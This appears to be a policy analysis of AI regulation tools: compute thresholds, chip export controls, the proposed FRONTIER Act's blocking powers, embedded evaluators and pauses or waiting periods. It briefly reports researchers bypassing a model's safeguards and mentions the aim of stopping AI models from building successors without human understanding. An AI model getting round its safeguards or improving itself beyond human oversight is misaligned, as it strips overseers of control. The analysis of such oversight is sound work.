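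Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The catch-up rate is usually the right one for testing a threshold, because it indicates when a developer using less compute than the threshold could match a model above it. That favours the higher estimates, though part of the measured catch-up may come from developers training their models to do well on the tests.

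All of this assumes that progress is steady. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research that speeds itself up with no extra chips or researchers, and the acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in that result too. If anything like this happens, a yearly review of the threshold would be too slow.

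Whether erosion matters depends on the threshold's purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, so the leading developers move further above a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match their capability from last year falls below it. A 10²⁶ threshold will work for years if the aim is to make the leading companies publish safety reports. But if it is meant to cover every model that can help someone build a biological weapon, it may fail within months of the first such model.

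A single threshold also can't serve both aims, because a legislature has to raise it to keep the number of covered models small and lower it to keep covering a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for roughly the first reason. Epoch AI's best guess is that the threshold would have to fall by a factor of ten a year to keep covering the same capability. Each reduction would cover many more small developers.

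### Predicting adaptation from what the rule counts

An assessor can predict much of the adaptation by listing everything that makes a model more capable and marking what the rule counts.

| Source of capability | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning afterwards | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Unclear | Counted |
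| Training the larger model that a small one learns from | Unclear | Unclear |
| Extra compute at the time of use | Not counted | Not counted |
| Better algorithms and cleaner data | Not counted | Not counted |

The second row covers more than it may seem to. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calling further training an update. Drafters can fix the problem in the fourth row. The version of New York's RAISE Act in Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also covered smaller models distilled from large ones.

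Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all the compute that customers use counts as training compute if a model keeps learning after release. A developer near the threshold will answer each question in its own favour. This will usually go unchallenged, because regulators in the EU and the US rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures anywhere.

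The list of gaps shows only how a developer could adapt. To predict whether it will, the assessor must compare the cost of adapting with the cost of the duties. If a chip can perform a thousand trillion operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $140 million. Suppose the duties above the threshold cost $1 million a year. No company that wants a model of that size would shrink it to save less than 1% of the bill, and the leading developers would fall behind their rivals if they did. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports a worry that companies will stay just below SB 53's compute or revenue threshold. Frontier companies seem unlikely to stay below the compute threshold to avoid the present duties.

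The forecast changes if a legislature attaches a heavier duty, such as a waiting period, to the same threshold. Under the earlier guess about the value of a week's lead, a 60-day wait would cost Anthropic about $560 million, four times the price of the training run. A developer would have good reason to split its work into smaller models or to use more compute when running a model. So even if a threshold sorts developers well under a reporting law, it may not under a waiting period. This applies to bills such as SB 27, which would exempt smaller models.

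EU law has a partial remedy. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, so a developer that stops just short of 10²⁵ FLOP may still be covered. This makes stopping short less attractive. The American state laws have no equivalent for an individual model. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

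### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The best-documented case of companies adapting to a technical threshold in AI involves chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Exporting a chip there required a licence if it exceeded limits on both how fast it did arithmetic and how fast it exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second).

Because both conditions had to hold for the restriction to apply, Nvidia had to change only one of them. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the same change to its next generation of chips to produce the H800. The slowdown was small enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of its time, on about two thousand H800s.

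In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted chips by their arithmetic performance, both in total and per unit of chip area. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The rule didn't limit memory speed, which matters a lot for running a finished model. So the second version of the rule hindered Chinese developers much more in training models than in running them.

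The rules have since loosened. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 too, but within months it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as fast at arithmetic as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The new policy limits memory speed as well as arithmetic speed.

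An assessor reading the 2022 text could have predicted the A800. The rule applied only to chips that met two conditions, one of which was much easier to give up than the other, and there was a large market for chips just below the line. SB 53's heavier duties likewise apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. A California State Assembly analysis explains that legislators added the revenue test, then set at $100 million, to spare start-ups. The test also spares a well-funded company with no product yet, however large its models are.

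A frontier developer would lose much more than Nvidia did by staying below a threshold, though. Nvidia could sell a weaker chip to China and keep selling the strong one everywhere else, but a frontier developer has no separate market for a deliberately weaker flagship model.

### Looking for a cluster below the line

When many companies face the same legal size threshold, their response to it can show up in data on company sizes. If the threshold has no effect, the number of companies should change smoothly around it. Unusually many companies just below the threshold and unusually few just above it mean that some companies changed their size, or their reported size, because of the law.

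France is the standard example because many of its labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. From this distribution, they estimated that the laws cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% rise in its labour costs. The method is attractive because it measures what firms did rather than what they told legislators about the burden.

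A cluster just below the threshold is very strong evidence that the threshold changed someone's conduct. But a law can also work as its drafters hope, changing what companies above the threshold do without leading any to stay below it, and then no cluster will appear. A cluster also can't show by itself whether companies really stayed small or only reported that they had. This would be a serious problem for AI models, because their developers supply the compute figures.

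The test can't yet be run on frontier models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute, and only nine of those estimates are in its high-precision class. Estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be estimated at 2 × 10²⁵. Another 22 models are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI can't rule out a higher figure. No model on the list falls between 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the range around the American threshold, but the list is too short to draw any conclusion from that. Most of the listed models also came out before the duties in Europe or California applied.

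More models would make it easier to rule out chance. Suppose that 2 out of 30 models would normally land just below a threshold, and an assessor finds 4. Chance alone would produce 4 or more about one time in seven. If there were 200 models and the number just below the threshold doubled from 13 to 26, chance alone would produce 26 or more only about one time in a thousand. Epoch AI projects that there could be 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. But the measurement error would remain unless developers had to report their compute and someone checked it.

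Until then, a single developer's planning documents would be better evidence than statistics. If a company planned a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, asked its lawyers about SB 53 and then trained at 9.5 × 10²⁵, the threshold constrained that company. An auditor with access to the files could establish this quickly.

### The case for a threshold, and Hooker's objection

Despite these faults, compute is hard to replace as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Large runs are also hard to hide. And a compute threshold exempts almost all developers, since only a dozen companies had passed even the lower threshold by mid-2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".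 They advise legislators to decide first what a threshold is for, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is much more critical, arguing that current thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. In one of its examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

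The example is a bit weaker than it looks. Meta's small Llama 3 model had 22 times fewer weights than Falcon but took only about 5 times less compute to train, because Meta used about 15 trillion fragments of text, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. That is still a large saving in seven months, and Hooker's main point that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is still holds.

But a threshold doesn't have to measure danger if it is only used to choose which developers to examine more closely. It then fails only if it misses developers who should be examined or flags those who needn't be. For a reporting duty, the second error matters little. For a ban or a long wait, both errors are serious, and Hooker's objection is hard to answer. Hooker recommends thresholds that change with the field and combine compute with other measures of risk. These would go out of date more slowly,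 but developers would find it harder to know before training whether the rule applied, and knowing that early is the main advantage of using compute.

### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model, for example by covering companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. They expect this to cover five to ten firms in the United States. Their proposal should go through the same steps as a compute threshold. For example, the spending threshold could be $1 billion a year on AI research, including compute.

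The specification also leaves the drafter to decide whether subsidiaries count together, whether a chip counts in full in the year it is bought, and whether compute used to serve customers counts as research. These questions are no easier than the ones about training compute, but accountants and tax authorities have dealt with similar ones for decades, and large companies already have auditors.

The range of models and activities covered changes more. Once a company is in scope, the rule covers its small models, its unreleased models and everything it does with them internally. OpenAI's o1-mini would have been covered from the start. It also wouldn't matter how a developer divided its compute between training and use, so most of the gaps in the table above would close.

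A frontier developer can't cut its research budget below $1 billion and still compete at the frontier, so it will try to relabel the spending. It might book researchers as product engineers, or have a cloud partner pay for the compute in exchange for shares. But the United States gives companies tax credits for research, so a developer that called its research something else could lose money. The partner arrangement is the more likely loophole, so a drafter should count compute that others provide, valued at its market price.

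The proposal does worst with small developers that follow the leaders. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the $140 million training run costs about $14 million a year later, and a company could match last year's frontier on a budget far below $1 billion. A fixed compute threshold would also miss that company's model, but a legislature could lower the threshold to cover it. A spending threshold low enough to cover the company would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies. Even today, a company that spent $300 million a year and put half of it into one training run would be above California's compute threshold and below the spending threshold.

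The two triggers fail in different cases, so a rule can use both. If a law covers any company that spends over $1 billion *or* has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer has to stay below both thresholds to avoid it. That is much harder than what Nvidia had to do in 2022. But the law would also cover more companies, including some start-ups that California's legislators meant to spare.

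## Testing a licence or a government power to block models

Short of a ban, the heaviest duty a threshold could trigger is to get permission first. Under a licence, a developer that trains or sells a covered model without permission breaks the law even if the model is harmless, so officials can stop the developer without proving any danger. Under a power to block, officials have to find the danger and act in time.

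The US government already has an improvised power to block models through export controls, which made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic traced the Commerce Department's decision to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until Commerce lifted the controls later that month. An assessor should therefore compare any new blocking power with what officials can already do through export law, which gives them considerable power over a model on sale but much less over one that a company's American staff use internally.

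### What the federal proposals would allow

None of the blocking powers now under discussion in Washington would require developers to hold a licence. The most fully worked out is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Large developers would also have to register, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration. It would license only the outside organisations that check the developers.

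The bill grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That draft would mainly require published safety frameworks, backed by fines, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, also from July, would leave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

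The other two proposals are harder to assess because nobody has officially published either text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, summarises the bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress.

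| Proposal | What the government could do | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | Secretary of Commerce | With two House committees since July |
| Great American AI Act | Require safety frameworks and seek fines of up to $1 million a day | Varies by duty | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act carries its frontier rules |
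| Lieu's shutdown bill | Order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | Block the release of a model it judges unsafe | Unsettled; companies could go to court | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask for a block on a release that poses an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | A judge | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

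Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to start again.

The two House bills with a blocking power make a company comply with a block while it contests it, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government has to win its case before it can block a model, which could be on sale in the meantime. This difference is decisive for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because no court order can retrieve the copies.

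Anthropic's public position on this has changed more than once. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei pointed to aircraft inspections as the example to follow and wanted an agency that could block or withdraw models. The October draft gave the final decision to a judge. In November Amodei again proposed a government power to block models, this time covering internal training and use as well as releases. The proposal included a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

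His November outline has three other elements that would inform such decisions. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

### What it takes to refuse a model

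To block a model, officials need legal authority, enough staff, information about the model and a standard to judge it by. Their decision then has to survive any court challenge. The FRONTIER Act's text is detailed enough to check against this list.

The proposal would give the Secretary of Commerce clear authority, including over internal use of models, but it would limit the government's use of other powers. Its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce repeated the June export controls and such a risk was a substantial part of its reason, the developer could ask a court to void them.

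The effect of a staff shortage depends on whether a model can go on sale without review. Epoch AI's projections imply nearly 60 new notable models a year above 10²⁶ FLOP between 2027 and 2030. If one team can examine a model in six weeks, an agency would need seven teams to review them all. With three teams, it could examine 26 a year. Under a licence, the rest would wait in a growing queue, and their developers would soon demand more examiners or easier approval. If the agency instead had a power to block, those models would go on sale unexamined and few people would notice.

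A deadline for the agency can turn the first situation into the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate every model before release, but developers may go ahead if it doesn't finish in time. The institute concludes that the less capacity the center has, the less the requirement binds developers. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

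The FRONTIER Act uses one standard for assessing a model and another for blocking it. Outside assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could block it only if the risk was also imminent. A model could therefore fail its assessment and stay in use.

The size of the gap depends on one definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a risk that some harm will happen. A government lawyer could argue that a model which might help a terrorist in three years presents that risk today. The developer's lawyer would reply that "imminent" has to mean the harm is close. The Secretary could block almost any model that fails its assessment under the government's reading, but almost none under the developer's.

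A judge would probably settle this. The bill requires the court to uphold a final order unless it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which favours the government on questions of evidence. But under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A drafter who wants the power to be binding should therefore make its meaning clear in the bill's text.

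The procedure also leaves Commerce little time. Suppose it serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, and Commerce can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If both sides use all their time, the ruling comes on 10 April and Commerce has five days to issue the final order. If it misses that deadline, it can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. The developer could lose 45 days before any judge looks at the evidence, since courts could hear only constitutional challenges until then.

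### Whether evaluators' access can bind

Officials can't block a model for a danger they don't know about, and the best current source of inside information is the access that developers voluntarily give to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

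These evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, but they can influence it by publishing their findings, or by the prospect that they will. A company is unlikely to end METR's access openly just before a damaging report, because it would look as if it had something to hide. It would be much easier to narrow the scope when an agreement comes up for renewal, or to ask for one more delay. Any loss of access will probably happen in these less visible ways, so an assessor should compare each new agreement with the last one. An evaluator that needs access to do its work may also soften its criticism to keep it.

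If a company postponed a release or added a safeguard after an evaluator objected, that would be good evidence that the evaluator's access already constrains the company. Internal messages confirming that order of events would be close to conclusive. A favourable report would be weak evidence, since the company might have behaved just as well unobserved.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't refuse it. Bank regulators can also order a bank to change its conduct and, in the end, close it. However, METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners can't do because their reports are confidential.

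A regulator with legal access and real powers can still fail if it doesn't use those powers quickly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings before the government saw them. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the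 matter to the Secretary.

The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which is a weakness. The bill partly offsets this by putting the verifier's licence at risk if a model it verified falls short, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to flag too much rather than too little. But the bill's penalties for developers cover only failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports. A developer that answered the reports but fixed nothing would avoid these penalties, unless the later regulations add a duty to fix what the verifier finds.

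### Pacing development by safety judgements

Amodei would also use safety judgements to control the speed of AI development. When a model reached a certain level of capability, the government would block further training or use until safety and security had improved to match. A developer would typically argue its side with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

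The AI Futures Project thinks this is currently the wrong way to set the pace, and prefers to limit the compute used for AI research. Lifland argues that officials could not avoid contested judgement calls, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

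An example with invented numbers shows why contested judgements are a problem. Suppose an agency reviews 60 models a year, of which two are too dangerous to use. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. In an average year it blocks 1.6 dangerous models and 5.8 safe ones, so nearly four out of five blocked models are safe. For half its blocks to be right, it would need to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to under 3%. Few people would learn which blocks were right, because blocked models are not released. The agency would hear constantly from angry developers and would probably start approving models it was unsure about.

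The developer also writes the safety case and knows far more about the model than the official reading the case. A limit on compute needs much less judgement, since an inspector can in principle count chips.

The case for safety judgements is that they address the danger directly. A compute limit slows a harmless model for medical research as much as one that could run a cyberattack, and it gives a developer no reward for making its models safer. It would also miss dangers that come from better algorithms. Under Amodei's approach, a developer that solves a safety problem can proceed sooner, so competition encourages safety research.

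Both sides want the government to be able to stop a clearly dangerous model. They disagree about whether that power could also regulate the ordinary pace of development, when the evidence is mixed and every month of delay costs somebody a lot of money. On present evidence, the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument. A regulator could probably defend one block a year after an alarming test result, but it would struggle to defend frequent decisions based on mixed evidence. That would change if tests became good enough that independent teams examining the same model nearly always reached the same verdict. An agency could measure this agreement before relying on the tests.

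### State laws and the charge of regulatory capture

The fight over adoption is mostly about whether a federal law should override state ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum. The group ran advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

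The two House texts would override different state laws. The Great American draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development. The FRONTIER Act has no end date, but it would override only state laws on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state law imposing a waiting period on developers would probably be suspended under the Great American draft, but it might well survive the FRONTIER Act.

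The FRONTIER Act could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now for the first year after enactment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill is meant to displace. The bill's text sets no later date for the override, so on a literal reading it would start on enactment, a year before the federal duty to publish a safety framework. A drafter could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

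In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approvingly quotes passages from Amodei's November essay. In them, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. But The Next Web had reported in October that Anthropic's leaked draft would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording was imprecise and would be rewritten.

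Company support hasn't made adoption much easier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies asking for them. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought this accusation before. Anthropic's continued support doesn't disprove the accusation, since a company seeking capture would also persist.

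A better reply is that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on the biggest companies, so they don't keep start-ups out. A licence would be easier to abuse. If an application cost $20 million and took three months, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of this year's likely revenue on it, while a start-up with $200 million in the bank would spend a tenth of its money and have nothing to sell while it waited.

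Capture can also favour one large company over another, when a rule requires what that company already does. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it little and a rival without them more. A blocking power would work against Anthropic if it is in the lead, as Karpf thought in September, because the power would affect the company with the most capable model first. So Sacks's charge has some force against parts of Amodei's plan but rather little against the blocking power, at least if officials apply it evenly. Neely's warning is more useful to drafters. He says that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet, and drafters can guard against this by comparing each clause with the baseline.

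### The chain of approvals

Even a popular rule needs many people to do their part. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky asked why a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, had achieved so little when hardly anyone opposed it. They counted 70 separate agreements that it had needed.

If *n* independent steps each have the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that they all succeed is *pⁿ*. Ten steps at 90% each all succeed only 35% of the time. Seventy steps at 99% each all succeed about half the time, so a plan can fail even though every step looks safe.

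The calculation usually gives too low a probability, because steps are rarely independent. A president who wants a law will push the agency to staff it and the lawyers to defend it. In the extreme case, where one common cause decides all ten steps, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. People also retry failed steps. If each of the ten steps allows a second attempt with the same odds, its chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole chain's rises from 35% to 90%.

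Sponsors also bargain, winning over opponents by cutting a penalty or dropping a duty. This makes a bill more likely to pass but weakens the rule. California's SB 53, for example, passed with a tenth of its original maximum penalty. An assessor who raises the odds of passage to account for bargaining should also lower the estimate of what the rule will do.

### The FRONTIER Act as a chain

The goal used here for the FRONTIER Act is that licensed verifiers have assessed the largest developers and reported to the government. The dates below assume that Congress moves fast in 2027. Each probability is a rough guess and assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

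| Step | If Commerce meets its deadline | If the rules take a year longer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a reintroduced bill | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 | 75% |
| The House passes it | Summer 2027 | Summer 2027 | 75% |
| The Senate passes it | September 2027 | September 2027 | 45% |
| The president signs it | October 2027 | October 2027 | 65% |
| Commerce appoints an under secretary and hires staff | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | 85% |
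| Commerce issues the rules | March 2028 | March 2029 | 80% |
| The rules survive lawsuits | During 2028 | During 2029 | 85% |
| Commerce licenses a verifier with room for clients | October 2028 | October 2029 | 85% |
| The developers hire verifiers and give them access | October 2029 | October 2030 | 90% |
| The first reports arrive | April 2030 | April 2031 | 95% |

The first four steps together have a chance of about 16%. Committee approval looks fairly likely, since 11 AI bills got that far over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The least likely step is passage in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bipartisan bill there within about a week. Nineteen days later, the negotiations were reported to have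 stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

The November elections improve the odds somewhat, because Democrats take over both chambers in January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But they may prefer their own bill. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

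The six steps after enactment have a 42% chance of all succeeding if they are independent and none can be retried. If each can be retried once, the chance rises to 89%, but the steps would finish later than the table shows. Including the steps before enactment, the overall chance is between 7% and 15%. A developer deciding how much to prepare should use this overall range, while a member of Congress should use the range from 42% to 89% because her own vote is one of the steps before enactment.

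The extra year in the third column is fairly generous to the government. The bill allows 180 days for the rules, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. Delay could let capable models fall below the bill's compute threshold, which the under secretary could raise by regulation but not lower. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling 10-fold a year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at enactment would take about 3 × 10²³ by April 2030.

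The emergency power depends on far fewer steps. It needs no regulations, so the Secretary could use it on the day the president signed the bill. For the first 45 days, it would require only that the Secretary be willing to use it and that the developer obey. Disobedience would cost up to $10 million a day, slightly more than the earlier guess at the value of a day's lead, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

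But the verifiers who are supposed to warn the Secretary wouldn't start reporting until 2030. Until then, warnings would have to come from developers' reports, voluntary evaluators, whistleblowers or the news. Congress could shorten that gap by letting existing evaluators such as METR act as provisional verifiers from the first day, with a legal right of access and the same duty to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

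## Testing a pause, a waiting period or a cap on research compute

A blocking power lets officials stop a particular model they think is dangerous. A pause, a waiting period or a research compute cap slows development in general, so officials don't have to judge each model. They do have to estimate how much the rule would slow development, which can be very different from the number of days written in it.

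### Why a six-week delay may cost two or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic stopped only one activity, so its researchers could still run experiments, improve the training data and look for more efficient methods. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 10-fold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) and a developer's stock of chips doubles every six months. Over six weeks, the methods improve by about 30% and the stock of chips grows by about 17%, so the postponed run has about 1.5 times the effective compute of the original. The developer gets a stronger model six weeks later. It mainly loses the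 help that the weaker model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

Stopping an activity delays progress only to the extent that progress depends on it. For a six-week halt to cause close to six weeks of delay, a drafter would have to stop experiments as well as training. If only training stops, unused improvements build up, which Lifland (2026) calls a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. These improvements can produce a sudden jump once training resumes, and somebody could steal them before then.

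Anthropic's delay may still have been useful. According to Lotz, Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Judging whether it was useful requires looking at what Anthropic fixed in those six weeks.

The delay also depends on how fast developers would otherwise move, and their progress is already uneven. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a slower pace prevented some of these setbacks, the net delay would be smaller than it looks. Parrack thinks developers might even get as far at a steady pace as they would by sprinting, which is plausible for a slowdown of a few weeks but hard to believe for one of a year.

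### What a full pause would do

A broader pause would stop the experiments as well. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a pause on all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Even this may delay progress by less time than the pause lasts, because factories would keep supplying chips in the meantime.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much a pause would delay a developer. In its model, a developer without a pause needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Its compute doubles every six months, and its research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Suppose a one-year pause begins at the start of those 18 months and the developer keeps buying chips to serve customers. When the pause ends, it has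 four times as much compute as when the pause began and does research twice as fast. It finishes after about 23 months, including the pause, which is a delay of about five months. If it had bought no chips during the pause, the delay would have been the full year.

A drafter who wants a year of delay therefore needs either to specify what happens to chip purchases or to let research restart gradually. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. A large stock of new chips could make the position worse. Leicht is more open to slowing down than to stopping, but complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice. That complaint is fair for most of the public statements, though the proposals for waiting periods and caps are more specific.

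### How the delays from a waiting period add up

Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. It would apply to frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities". The initial period would be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make it much longer.

During each wait, researchers lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one, but the delays add up. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and a developer has just finished model 1. With model 1's help, model 2 would take six months. Model 3 would take another three months, and model 4 another month and a half. Under a two-month waiting period, research would run at half speed for the first two months after each model is finished, so each wait would add one month to the development of the next model.

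| | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |
| Model 3 | Month 9 | Month 11 | 2 months |
| Model 4 | Month 10.5 | Month 13.5 | 3 months |

By model 4, a two-month rule has cost three months. In general, if a new model multiplies research speed by *r*, each wait costs

*length of the wait × (1 − 1/r)*

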